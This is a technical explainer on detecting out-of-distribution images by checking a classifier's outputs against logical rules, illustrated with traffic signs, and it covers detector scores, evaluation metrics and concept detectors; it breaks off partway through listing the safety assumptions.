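# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by checking a neural classifier's outputs against a logical knowledge base

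## Out-of-distribution detection and the idea of checking for contradictions

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. For every new image, it returns a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to one. The list has no entry for "something else", so if sofas are not on it, a photograph of a sofa still receives one of the trained labels, sometimes with a very high probability. This is a safety problem in a car or a hospital, so engineers want a second mechanism that flags such images before anything acts on the label.

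In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024) trained a classifier on photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign and then fed it unrelated images. It labelled one of these "priority road" with 100% confidence. Two other networks, one for colour and one for shape, classified the same image as a red square. German priority-road signs are square but yellow, so at least one of the three predictions must be wrong, and the image is suspect however confident the classifier was. The method uses several networks to describe the same image and written rules to check whether the descriptions can all be true of something from the training domain.

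### What "out of distribution" means

Training images come from some probability distribution, usually written $p_{data}$. An input $x$ is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is very improbable under that distribution, which Kirchheim and colleagues write as $p_{data}(x) < \alpha$ for some small cut-off $\alpha$. Every other input is in-distribution (ID). Nobody can compute $p_{data}$ for photographs, so a detector instead computes an outlier score $D(x)$, which should be higher when the input is more likely to be OOD. The detector flags the input if $D(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. Lowering $\tau$ catches more outliers but also raises more false alarms.

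Researchers disagree about what a detector should catch. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls the task "notoriously ill-defined". Earlier work looked for inputs from new classes, for which no trained label could be right (semantic shift). Some later work also includes images whose label still holds but whose appearance has changed, such as a noisy photograph or a cartoon of a familiar object (covariate shift). The density definition covers both, since a stop sign buried in snow may be as improbable under the training distribution as a sofa. The traffic-sign tests use unrelated images, so they test for semantic shift.

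### The ordinary detectors

Most detectors compute their score from numbers that the classifier produces anyway. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The last layer of the network outputs one raw number per class, the logit $f(x)_y$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. MSP takes the highest of these and puts a minus sign in front, so that low confidence means a high outlier score:

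$$D(x) = -\max_y \frac{\exp(f(x)_y/T)}{\sum_i \exp(f(x)_i/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a larger value flattens the probabilities. The image that the classifier took for a priority-road sign has an MSP score of about −1, the lowest possible, so any threshold that flags it would also flag almost every other image.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of about 94%, and so do logits of 10, 7 and 6. Scores computed directly from the logits keep this information. One such score is the highest logit. Another is the energy score, $-\log \sum_i \exp(f(x)_i)$, which is about −4.1 for the first set of logits and −10.1 for the second. The lower energy marks the second input as more safely ID, although MSP ranks the two equally.

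Other methods use the features, the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits. The Mahalanobis method fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each ID class and measures the distance from a new image to the nearest class's centre, giving more weight to deviations in directions where ID features vary little. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features with logits. It measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID features mostly vary, converts that amount into the logit of an imaginary extra class, and uses that class's probability as the score. ReAct caps the network's activations, because OOD images can produce unusually large ones, and then computes a score such as energy from the capped activations.

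### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives five OOD images scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, and five ID images scores of 0.60, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, with ties counting half. The ten images form 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The OOD image at 0.30 scores lower than the ID images at 0.60 and 0.50. In the other 23 pairs, the OOD image scores higher, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 92%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

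FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. With only five OOD images, the detector has to catch all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.30. Two of the five ID images score above that, which makes FPR95 40%. The single low-scoring OOD image lowers AUROC by 8 points and raises FPR95 by 40 points.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is based on precision, the share of flagged images that really are OOD. To compute it, we lower the threshold step by step, record the precision each time another OOD image is caught, and average the recorded values. Here the first four OOD images are caught with no false alarms, and there are two false alarms by the time the fifth is caught. The precision values are therefore 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5/7, and their average, called AUPR-OUT, is 94.3%. AUPR-IN is computed the same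 way from the bottom of the ranking, with ID images as the target, and is 92.7% here. Precision depends on how many images of each kind the test set contains, so AUPR figures from different test sets are hard to compare.

Many papers reverse the roles of ID and OOD images in FPR95. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images and report the percentage of OOD images that are also accepted. For the ten images, this gives 20% instead of 40%.

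Kirchheim and colleagues ran the ordinary detectors on three ID datasets: traffic signs, primates and fruit. These are the FPR95 values in the first sense, in percent, averaged over ten training runs and several OOD collections:

| Detector | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2.54 | 22.13 | 18.35 |
| Energy | 2.26 | 12.32 | 18.55 |
| ReAct | 2.21 | 5.56 | 50.98 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.11 | 7.69 | 0.36 |
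| ViM | 6.08 | 1.74 | 0.06 |

ViM is the best of the five on primates and fruit but the worst on traffic signs. ReAct does well on primates but flags half of the ordinary fruit as out-of-distribution. A detector's rank in one domain is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do in another. Even the baseline makes few errors on traffic signs, so any new method has little room to improve on it.

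### Do these detectors answer the right question?

For the tests in the table, Kirchheim and colleagues took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained them further to tell the ID classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of their ICML position paper, that detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained to separate ID classes is misconceived. They think pre-training on many classes helps but does not solve the problem. Training a network to separate cats from dogs rewards features that distinguish those two animals, but not features that distinguish either from an airplane. If an airplane shares the features that mark dogs, the network will label it a dog with high confidence. A feature distance measures whether the features are unusual, and a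 softmax score measures whether the choice between the trained labels is close, but neither gives the probability that the image came from a different distribution.

To support this, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Relying on confidence can also cause ID images to be mistaken for OOD ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's confidence is low. Separating these photographs from OOD images by confidence gave an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 larger models, logit-based scores accepted over 60% of OOD images on average when set to accept 95% of ID images.

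Li and colleagues also tried to find out how much of the error a better score could remove. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector can do, and treated its remaining error as a lower bound. Even for a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, this error stayed above 5% on a hard test. I think the bound applies only to linear separators, since a curved boundary might do better on the same features. But the gap between this classifier and the real detectors was also large, and that finding holds even if the bound does not.

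The usual fixes do little better in their tests. Averaging over several networks, or over the uncertainty in one network's weights, measures uncertainty about the labels. That uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates, but OOD images remain just as possible. Adding an "anything else" class helps only against outliers that resemble its training examples. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as the ID classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.

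A perfect model of $p_{data}$ would not satisfy them either. Suppose ID data come from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data from an identical curve centred on 2. Scoring each point by its improbability under the ID curve gives an AUROC of about 86%, because ID points near −2 are as improbable as OOD points near 2. Ranking the points from left to right gives 92%. This part of the argument is an objection to defining OOD by density. The ID point at −2 is an outlier if OOD means "improbable under the training distribution", but not if it means "from another source".

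The strongest empirical reply to the idea that classifiers learn only the bare minimum that separates their classes predates the paper. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) showed that classifiers with higher accuracy on their trained classes are also better at recognising images from new classes, which would be surprising if that idea were true. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the correlation holds across training objectives and architectures. However, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a comparison of 56 models, found that accuracy gains from sophisticated training methods do not reliably improve OOD detection and can harm it.

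Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of OOD data, and that overlap between the ID and OOD distributions is one cause of failure. They also found that the task is learnable for images when the outliers differ clearly from the ID images in both content and style. Recent measurements are consistent with these results. A reference detector in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) had an FPR95 of 1.09% on images from other domains and 81.21% on unfamiliar classes from the same domain. On the difficult benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the best supervised detector missed 64.4% of the outliers. Some bad results have a simpler cause, however. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced one to a class the model had been trained on that had ended up in the OOD test set, and correcting this raised the AUROC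 from 0.326 to 0.911.

Li and colleagues are right that training on ID classes guarantees nothing, and their case is strongest for outliers that resemble the ID classes. Ordinary scores often detect a sofa among traffic signs. Their objection also applies to the colour and shape networks, which learn from ID images too. However, the rules supply the fact that priority-road signs are yellow, so no network has to learn it.

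### The logic the method needs

A predicate is a statement about an object that is either true or false, such as RED(x), "x is red". Negation, written ¬, reverses it: ¬RED(x) is true when x is not red. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for all". An implication, A → B, reads "if A, then B"; A is its antecedent. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, use these pieces to write a rule about stop signs:

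$$\forall x:\ class(x) = stop\ sign \rightarrow colour(x) = red \wedge shape(x) = octagon$$

The implication "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A blue stop sign therefore breaks the stop-sign rule, but a yellow priority-road sign does not, because it isn't a stop sign and the antecedent is false. Logicians count the implication as true in that case. If a false antecedent made the rule false, every sign other than a stop sign would violate it, and a set of rules for 43 types of sign would reject every image. However, this convention also means that a red octagon the classifier labels "priority road" does not break the stop-sign rule, so the error can be detected only with the rule for priority-road signs.

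Separate networks, the concept detectors, each predict one property of the image: class "stop sign", colour "blue", shape "octagon". Together these predictions form the predicted state of the image. A program checks this state against the knowledge base, the collection of rules that ID images should satisfy. The state breaks the rule that stop signs are red, so the 2024 detector flags the image outright, while the 2025 version adjusts the outlier score according to the weight of the broken rule. If the colour network had predicted red, the state would have satisfied the rule, and the decision would have depended on the rest of the score, such as the detectors' confidence.

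## Concept detectors: turning an image into a list of attributes

The stop-sign rule refers to a class, a colour and a shape, but an image file contains only pixel values. Concept detectors infer these attributes from the pixels. The colour detector, for example, returns a probability for each colour. Kirchheim and colleagues write a detector as a function $f_i: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Z}_i$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible images and $\mathcal{Z}_i$ is the set of values that concept $i$ can take. A rule requires one definite value, so the detector reports the most probable one, even if another is almost as probable. The outlier score can still use the probabilities.

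A detector does not have to be a neural network. For example, a short program could report a colour by measuring the average hue in the middle of the image. Kirchheim and his co-authors, however, used neural networks throughout their experiments.

### Training the networks

For traffic signs, Kirchheim and Ortmeier trained three networks, one each for class, colour and shape. Their training differed only in the labels, so the same photograph was labelled "stop sign" for one network, "red" for another and "octagon" for the third. Each was a 40-layer image network (WideResNet-40), pre-trained on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then trained for ten passes through 35,000 sign images of 32 × 32 pixels. After every batch of 32 images, the training algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct value.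 If the colour network assigns "red" a probability of 0.9 for a red sign, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30.

Three output layers on one shared network would take less computation, but Kirchheim and colleagues kept the networks separate because they suspected that detectors sharing a network would tend to make mistakes on the same images.

A multi-class network picks exactly one value, which suits a concept such as the type of a traffic sign. Several yes/no networks are better for attributes that can occur together, such as grey hair and lipstick in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For CelebA, Kirchheim and Ortmeier selected 14 attributes and trained yes/no networks (18-layer ResNets) on larger images of 224 × 224 pixels.

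When the values exclude each other, either design can work. For the primate images, Kirchheim and colleagues used one network to choose among 16 classes and seven yes/no networks for broader categories such as "ape" and "monkey". They note that one multi-class network per level of the hierarchy would also have been possible. Such a network cannot label an animal as both an ape and a monkey, so the rules would not need to forbid it. Three yes/no networks for ape, monkey and lemur can produce eight combinations of answers, only three of which name exactly one group. The other five, including "none of these", provide more ways to notice that something is wrong with an image, but using three networks also creates more chances for a mistake on an ordinary one.

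A yes/no network also needs negative examples to train on. In the primate dataset, monkeys and lemurs serve as negative examples for "ape", but there are none for "primate". Kirchheim and colleagues could therefore train the "primate" detector only in a variant of their method that uses auxiliary outliers, which are OOD images collected for training.

### Labels that come with the class

The three networks need three sets of labels, but the traffic-sign dataset gives only the type of each sign. Regulations fix the colour and shape of every type, so a table with 43 rows can supply the other two sets without anyone labelling the images by hand. For example, a program adds "red" and "octagon" to every image labelled "stop sign". CelebA's attributes, by contrast, required manual annotation, and Kirchheim and Ortmeier cite earlier work that found many errors in those labels.

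Derived labels record a sign's official colour, which can differ from the colour of the pixels because the dataset includes signs in poor light and bad weather. A stop sign photographed at dusk may look grey, but its label is still "red", so the network learns to compensate for the lighting. Derived labels can be false for objects whose appearance isn't regulated. In the fruit experiment, labels derived from the rule that bananas are yellow would mark a green banana as yellow.

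The main drawback of derived labels is that class completely determines colour in the training data. A colour network can therefore reach a low loss without using colour, by recognising a stop sign from its lettering and outline and returning "red" because every stop sign had that label. On ordinary signs, it gives the same answers as a network that uses colour. On a blue stop sign, a network that uses colour reports "blue", which breaks the rule, but one that recognises the class reports "red", and the sign passes the check. A colour network that relies on class is also likely to be fooled by the same unfamiliar images as the class network, since both respond to similar features.

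Colour is the simpler cue and so probably the one a network learns, but the labels don't enforce this. In an encouraging example from Kirchheim and colleagues, the class network predicted with 96.35% confidence that a partly hidden traffic sign was "keep right", a blue circle, while the other two networks correctly predicted yellow and square. Those two networks avoided the class network's error, but they might have done so by recognising a priority-road sign rather than detecting its colour and shape. A better test would be to train the colour network without stop signs and then check whether it predicts red for them.

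Research on concept bottleneck models deals with a related problem. These models first predict named concepts and then predict the class from the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage by the inequality

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the detector's output and $Y$ is the class. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage means that the detector's output gives away more about the class than the concept itself would. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it arises when the output is a probability instead of a definite value. If a colour detector typically gives 0.93 for "red" on stop signs and 0.97 on yield signs, the decimals distinguish two signs of the same colour.

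The rule check uses only definite values, so it discards the decimals. The inequality also does not reveal the problem with derived labels. If the colour detector is right about every ordinary sign, $\hat{C}_i$ equals $C_i$ and the two sides are equal, whichever cue the network uses. The difference appears only on unusual images, which are the ones the check is meant to detect.

Concept outputs can leak extra information even when the labels are made by hand. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on CelebA's manual labels, with gender as the class. They sorted the other 39 attributes from least to most correlated with gender, then predicted gender from the first attribute, the first two, and so on, once using the true attributes and once using the model's outputs. The model's outputs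 predicted gender better, with an average advantage of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the outputs for attributes that should have little to do with gender contained a good deal of information about it. That model uses one network for all its concepts and passes on their numerical scores, so separate networks that output definite values may leak less.

### True state, predicted state and accumulating errors

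The true state of an image is the list of its concepts' actual values, $z = \langle z_1, \ldots, z_N \rangle$. For a photograph of a stop sign, it is ⟨stop sign, red, octagon⟩. The predicted state, $\hat{z} = \langle f_1(x), \ldots, f_N(x) \rangle$, differs from the true state whenever a detector makes a mistake, and the rule check uses only the predicted state. An image of a sofa has no complete true state, because no value of the class concept fits it.

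A predicted state is right only if every entry is right. Kirchheim and colleagues' Proposition 3 describes what happens when another detector joins the system. With $z'$ and $\hat{z}'$ for the longer lists, it reads

$$p(\hat{z}' = z' \mid x) \leq p(\hat{z} = z \mid x)$$

Adding a detector cannot raise the probability that the whole list is right. The longer list is right only if the shorter list and the new detector are both right. Its probability of being right is therefore the probability that the shorter list is right, multiplied by the probability that the new detector is right when the shorter list is. This second factor is at most 1.

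If the detectors' errors are independent, the probability that the whole state is right is the product of their accuracies. Eight detectors that are each 98% accurate are all right on $0.98^8 \approx 85\%$ of inputs. Here is the same calculation for other numbers of detectors and other accuracies:

| Detectors | Each 90% accurate | Each 98% accurate | Each 99.5% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (as for traffic signs) | 72.9% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
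| 8 (as for primates) | 43.0% | 85.1% | 96.1% |
| 14 (as for faces) | 22.9% | 75.4% | 93.2% |
| 40 (all CelebA attributes) | 1.5% | 44.6% | 81.8% |

This figure assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower. The whole state is right 98% of the time if the eight 98% detectors all fail on the same 2% of images, but only 84% of the time if no two of them ever fail on the same image. Independent errors are therefore close to the worst case for getting the whole state right, but they make contradictions much easier to find, because detectors that fail together may agree on the same wrong answer.

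A wrong predicted state does not always cause a false alarm. If the class network labels a 30 km/h limit sign as a 50 km/h limit sign, the state is wrong but still satisfies the rules, because both signs are red circles. In the example of eight detectors, the 15% of inputs with an error is therefore an upper limit on false alarms from the rules, provided that the true attributes of every ordinary image satisfy them.

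In the primate experiment, the class network alone was wrong on 18.6% of ordinary primate images, so the whole state could be right on at most 81.4%, however good the seven yes/no networks were. Kirchheim and colleagues found that the class network was wrong on 46.8% of the primate images that the rules rejected. It was right on the other 53.2%, so at least one yes/no network must have made a mistake on each of those. Improving the class network would therefore remove only some of the false alarms.

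Better networks seem to help. Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the traffic-sign experiment with several architectures and measured how well broken rules alone separated ordinary signs from outliers. The AUROC was 81.9% with ResNet-18 and 90.3% with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. But the transformer worked on enlarged images, so the architecture may not account for the whole improvement.

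### Running cost and numerical concepts

Each detector requires its own pass through a network, so computation grows linearly with the number of detectors. The detectors do not need each other's results, so they can run at the same time. With enough hardware, eight detectors take about as long as the slowest of them, but they still use roughly eight times the memory and energy of one.

Checking the rules adds little to the networks' running time. Kirchheim and Ortmeier found that checking 43 rules on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor took several milliseconds per batch of images. For batches of more than 128 images, the networks accounted for most of the running time.

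So far, every concept has had a fixed list of values. A concept can also be a number, such as the angle at which a sign is tilted, and a rule could require that angle to lie within a certain range. Kirchheim and colleagues regard this as a straightforward extension because Prolog, the language they used for their rules, can already compare numbers. However, the definition of a correct state would need a tolerance, because an estimated angle is almost never exactly right. The outlier score would also need another measure of the network's confidence, because a network that outputs a single number has no highest class probability.

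### Detectors without concept labels

Few domains have regulations that supply the labels, and manual annotation is slow, so an alternative is to let an algorithm find the concepts. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2023), Choi, Raghuram and colleagues searched a classifier's features for directions that explain why an OOD detector accepts some images and rejects others. They needed auxiliary outliers but no concept labels. For images that the classifier labelled "dolphin", two of the most important directions corresponded to dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea. These directions help explain the detector's decisions, but they have no names, so a person has to work out what they represent before anyone can write a rule about them. They also come from the classifier's own features, so they do not provide an independent check on how it classifies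 the image.

Vision-language models make it possible to build a detector from the names of the attributes. CLIP, the best-known example, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on hundreds of millions of images with accompanying text. Both encoders map their input to a list of numbers in the same space, where matching images and texts end up close together. To use CLIP as a colour detector, a program compares the image with phrases such as "a red traffic sign" and "a blue traffic sign" and reports the colour in the closest phrase. Alternatively, the program can put the question "Is this sign red?" to a model that answers questions about images.

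Liu, Nian and colleagues (2024), in *COOD*, used CLIP with a large vocabulary of concepts to detect outliers among photographs that can contain several kinds of object. They asked GPT-4 for the features, broader categories and typical companions of each known label, and called the answers positive concepts. The negative concepts are dictionary words that have little to do with any known label. For an image $I$, the score is

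$$S(I) = w_B\,\mu_k(B, I) - w_P\,\mu_k(P, I) - w_N\,\mu_k(N, I)$$

Here $B$, $P$ and $N$ are the known labels, the positive concepts and the negative concepts, and $\mu_k$ is the image's average similarity to the $k$ closest phrases in a set. A low score marks an outlier. A simplified version uses weights of 2, 1 and 1, so an image with similarities of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.20 scores 0.14, and one with 0.22, 0.22 and 0.27 scores −0.05. The minus sign before the positive concepts is odd, because Liu and colleagues also write that similarity to these concepts should raise the score.

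COOD reached an AUROC of about 95% on two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC and COCO, without any training. Its advantage over earlier CLIP methods was larger on COCO than on Pascal VOC. With ImageNet images as the outliers, it scored 95.1% on COCO, where no other CLIP method in the comparison exceeded 90.2%. On Pascal VOC it scored 94.32%, nearly the same as the 94.31% scored by a combination of two earlier methods.

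Later work has continued in this direction. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) examines how prompts for known and unknown classes separate images in the shared space, and reports that this works better than image-only methods. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) also needs no training images or labels from the target domain. These methods compute a score from similarities. COOD, for example, doesn't label an image "red" or "octagon", so a program has no predicted state to check against rules. Its AUROC is also no evidence that CLIP identifies individual attributes correctly.

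### How reliable are vision-language models on attributes?

Debole and colleagues measured this directly. They had three models label attributes in three datasets and compared the results with the datasets' own annotations. CLIP used similarity to a text description. Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects described in words, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images, reported whether each attribute was present. In the table, the first number is precision, the share of reported attributes that were correct, and the second is recall, the share of correct attributes that the model reported, both averaged over all attributes:

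| Dataset | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated shapes (42 attributes) | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| CelebA faces (39 attributes) | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Birds (112 attributes) | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO's bird labels are good enough to be useful. The results are worst for the computer-generated shapes, even though the traffic-sign rules rely on colour and shape. Because the models must have encountered colours and shapes many times, Debole and colleagues suspect that these simple renderings lie outside the models' own training distribution. If they are right, the reported attributes may become unreliable on unusual images, where an OOD check needs them most. However, an image that is unfamiliar to a traffic-sign classifier, such as a photo of a sofa, may be familiar to CLIP, which was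 probably trained on many such images. Engineers can rarely check in advance whether an image will be familiar to the model because, as *OODBench* (2026) points out, the training data of most vision-language models are not accessible.

Poor attribute predictions can also go unnoticed if people check only the final classification. Debole and colleagues trained several bottleneck models on labels from vision-language models. On CelebA, these models predicted gender about as well as, or better than, the model trained on manual labels, but they predicted attributes much worse.

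Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger models than the ones in the table may do better. But in *What Remains OOD?* (2026), Luo, Yang and colleagues tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concept phrases and more than 30,000 images, and found that later models were not consistently better than earlier ones. Models that improved overall did not always improve in every category of concept, and all 37 did worse on a harder subset of about 14,000 images. Anyone replacing trained detectors with a vision-language model therefore has to measure its accuracy on the concepts that the rules mention.

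## Valid and invalid states: how rules divide the state space

A rule check takes the predicted state and returns one of two answers, so it divides everything the detectors could report into two groups. The state space $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all possible reports. Formally, it is the Cartesian product of the concepts' value sets,

$$\mathcal{Z} = \mathcal{Z}_1 \times \mathcal{Z}_2 \times \cdots \times \mathcal{Z}_N$$

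which contains every way of choosing one value for each concept. Its size is the product of the sizes of the value sets. The traffic-sign detectors distinguish 43 classes and 40 pairs of colour and shape, so there are 43 × 40 = 1,720 states. One of them is ⟨stop sign, blue, circle⟩, although no such sign exists.

A state $z$ satisfies the knowledge base if every rule in it is true of that state, which logicians write as $z \models KB$. Kirchheim and colleagues define a function $sat_{KB}(z)$ that returns 1 for such a state and 0 for any other. The valid set is then

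$$\mathcal{S} = \{z \in \mathcal{Z} : sat_{KB}(z) = 1\}$$

and all states outside $\mathcal{S}$ are invalid.

For traffic signs, the knowledge base contains one rule per class, and each rule specifies one colour and one shape. The stop-sign rule allows one of the 40 colour-shape pairs for stop signs and excludes the other 39. It excludes nothing for the other 42 classes, because an implication with a false antecedent is true. Together, the 43 rules exclude 43 × 39 = 1,677 states and leave 43 valid states, one per class, which make up 2.5% of the state space.

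### Four states checked by hand

To test a state against the stop-sign rule, we check whether its class is "stop sign" and whether its colour and shape are those of a red octagon. The last column gives the result for all 43 rules:

| State | Stop sign? | Red octagon? | Stop-sign rule | Whole knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨stop sign, red, octagon⟩ | yes | yes | satisfied | valid |
| ⟨stop sign, red, circle⟩ | yes | no | broken | invalid |
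| ⟨priority road, yellow, square⟩ | no | no | satisfied | valid |
| ⟨priority road, red, octagon⟩ | no | yes | satisfied | invalid |

The red circle has the right colour for a stop sign but the wrong shape, and the "and" in the rule means that both must match. The red octagon labelled "priority road" is invalid only because it breaks the rule for priority-road signs.

The class network outputs exactly one class, so only one of the 43 antecedents can be true, and a state can break at most one rule. The explanation for a rejected image is therefore short, but it does not identify the faulty detector. We could repair ⟨stop sign, red, circle⟩ by changing the shape to an octagon or the class to a speed limit, and the rules give no reason to prefer either repair.

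### One-way and two-way rules

The stop-sign rule works in one direction: if something is a stop sign, it is a red octagon. It also implies that anything other than a red octagon is not a stop sign, which is the same statement turned round. But it leaves open whether a red octagon could be some other sign. A two-way rule closes that gap:

$$class(x) = stop\ sign \leftrightarrow colour(x) = red \wedge shape(x) = octagon$$

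This rule is true when both sides are true or both are false. On its own, it excludes the 39 states in which a stop sign has the wrong appearance and the 42 states in which a red octagon has another class label, 81 in all.

In the full knowledge base, the two-way version of the stop-sign rule excludes no additional states. If the stop sign is the only red octagon among the 43 classes, the rules for the other 42 classes require a different appearance, so they already exclude the 42 states that pair a red octagon with another label. The reverse direction, that a red octagon must be a stop sign, matters only while some classes have no rule. For example, an engineer who knew what stop signs look like but not priority-road signs could use the two-way rule to reject a red octagon labelled "priority road".

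Two-way rules are a mistake for signs that look alike. The 30 km/h and 50 km/h limits are both red circles, so a rule that something is a 30 km/h limit if and only if it is a red circle makes every correctly recognised 50 km/h limit invalid. The matching rule for 50 km/h does the same to every 30 km/h limit. A correct reverse rule would list all the possibilities, so that if something is a red circle, it is a 30 km/h limit, a 50 km/h limit, or another sign with that appearance.

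### Signs that share a colour and a shape

Kirchheim and colleagues write that their rules associate each sign with "a unique combination of color and shape". This must mean that each sign has only one combination, not that no two signs share one, because there are 43 classes and only 40 color-shape pairs. In practice, many signs share a combination because sign designers reuse a few of them. Speed limit signs are red circles, for example, and the signs for "keep right", "keep left" and roundabouts are blue circles.

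The rules therefore cannot detect confusion within such a group, even when it could seriously affect how a car drives, such as reading a 30 km/h limit as 50 km/h. They can also miss a sign from outside the 43 classes. An unfamiliar prohibition sign, for example, may also be a red circle, and if the class network labels it as a speed limit, the state contains no contradiction.

In effect, the check converts the class label into the colour and shape it implies and compares them with the colour and shape the other networks predict. The class network distinguishes 43 signs, but the check can use those distinctions only between signs that differ in colour or shape.

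This also explains why the share of valid states is a poor estimate of the share of outliers that will go undetected. It would be a good estimate if outliers produced all 1,720 states equally often. Suppose instead that the class network labels 40% of outliers as red circular signs, and that the colour and shape networks independently report a red circle for 40% of outliers. Then 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of outliers pass as red circles alone, more than six times the 2.5% estimated from the count of states. If the networks tend to report a red circle for the same images, the percentage is even higher.

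Engineers have to add a concept to separate signs that have the same colour and shape. For example, a detector that reads the number on a sign, combined with rules that link each speed limit to its number, would catch a 30 km/h sign labelled as 50 km/h. More rules about colour and shape would not help, because both signs already satisfy any such rule that is true.

### Adding a rule can only remove valid states

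Kirchheim and colleagues' Proposition 4 describes what happens to the valid set when a knowledge base grows. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the valid set of the old knowledge base and $\mathcal{S}'$ the valid set after we add a rule $\varphi$. The proposition is that $\mathcal{S}' \subseteq \mathcal{S}$, which means that every state in the new set was already in the old one. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any state $z$ in $\mathcal{S}'$. By definition, it satisfies every rule in the new knowledge base.
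2. The new knowledge base contains all the old rules, so $z$ satisfies all of those.
3. A state that satisfies all the old rules belongs to $\mathcal{S}$, so $z$ is in $\mathcal{S}$.

Adding a rule $\varphi$ to the knowledge base keeps only the valid states that also satisfy $\varphi$. The valid set stays the same if $\varphi$ already follows from the other rules, and it becomes empty if $\varphi$ contradicts them.

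In Kirchheim and colleagues' introductory example, points on a plane are either blue or orange. Three yes/no concepts record whether a point is in the right half, whether it is in the top half and whether it is orange, which gives eight states. The rule that blue points lie in the top right quadrant removes three of the four blue states, leaving five valid states. The rule that orange points lie in the bottom left quadrant removes three of the four orange states, leaving two. For traffic signs, there are 1,720 states and each of the 43 rules removes 39, so $k$ rules leave $1{,}720 - 39k$.

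Kirchheim and Ortmeier measured how much these removals help, using their weighted version of the check. With only a few of the traffic-sign rules, the check barely outperformed random guessing. Its performance rose steadily as they added more, and the stop-sign rule produced an especially large gain. Each rule affects only images given its class label, so the gain was probably large because the class network labelled many of the outliers "stop sign".

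Adding a concept also leaves every invalid state invalid, whatever the new detector outputs, provided that the old detectors and rules stay the same. This is because the broken rule does not involve the new concept. For example, Kirchheim and colleagues added a yes/no detector for whether an image shows a traffic sign, which doubles the state space to 3,440. Without a rule about the new concept, the number of valid states also doubles, to 86. The rule that every ID image shows a traffic sign brings it back to 43. In their tests, the other networks classified one outlier as a yellow, square priority-road sign, which is a valid combination, but the system rejected the image because the new detector's output was "no sign".

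Kirchheim and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, adding concepts and rules makes a system "increasingly unusable but not increasingly unsafe". The additions can only make the system reject more images, so it still catches every outlier that the rules caught before. However, it may also reject more ordinary images. For example, if the colour network misreads a stop sign as blue, the system accepts the image until someone adds the stop-sign rule, after which it raises a false alarm. At the extreme, a contradictory knowledge base has no valid states, so the system rejects every image, whether or not it is an outlier.

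The safety part of this conclusion depends on two assumptions that engineers may not be able to satisfy. The first is that rejecting an image is harmless. If a car ignored every sign that the check rejected, a false alarm on a real stop sign would be dangerous, so a safe system needs a fallback, such as slowing down or asking the driver to take over.

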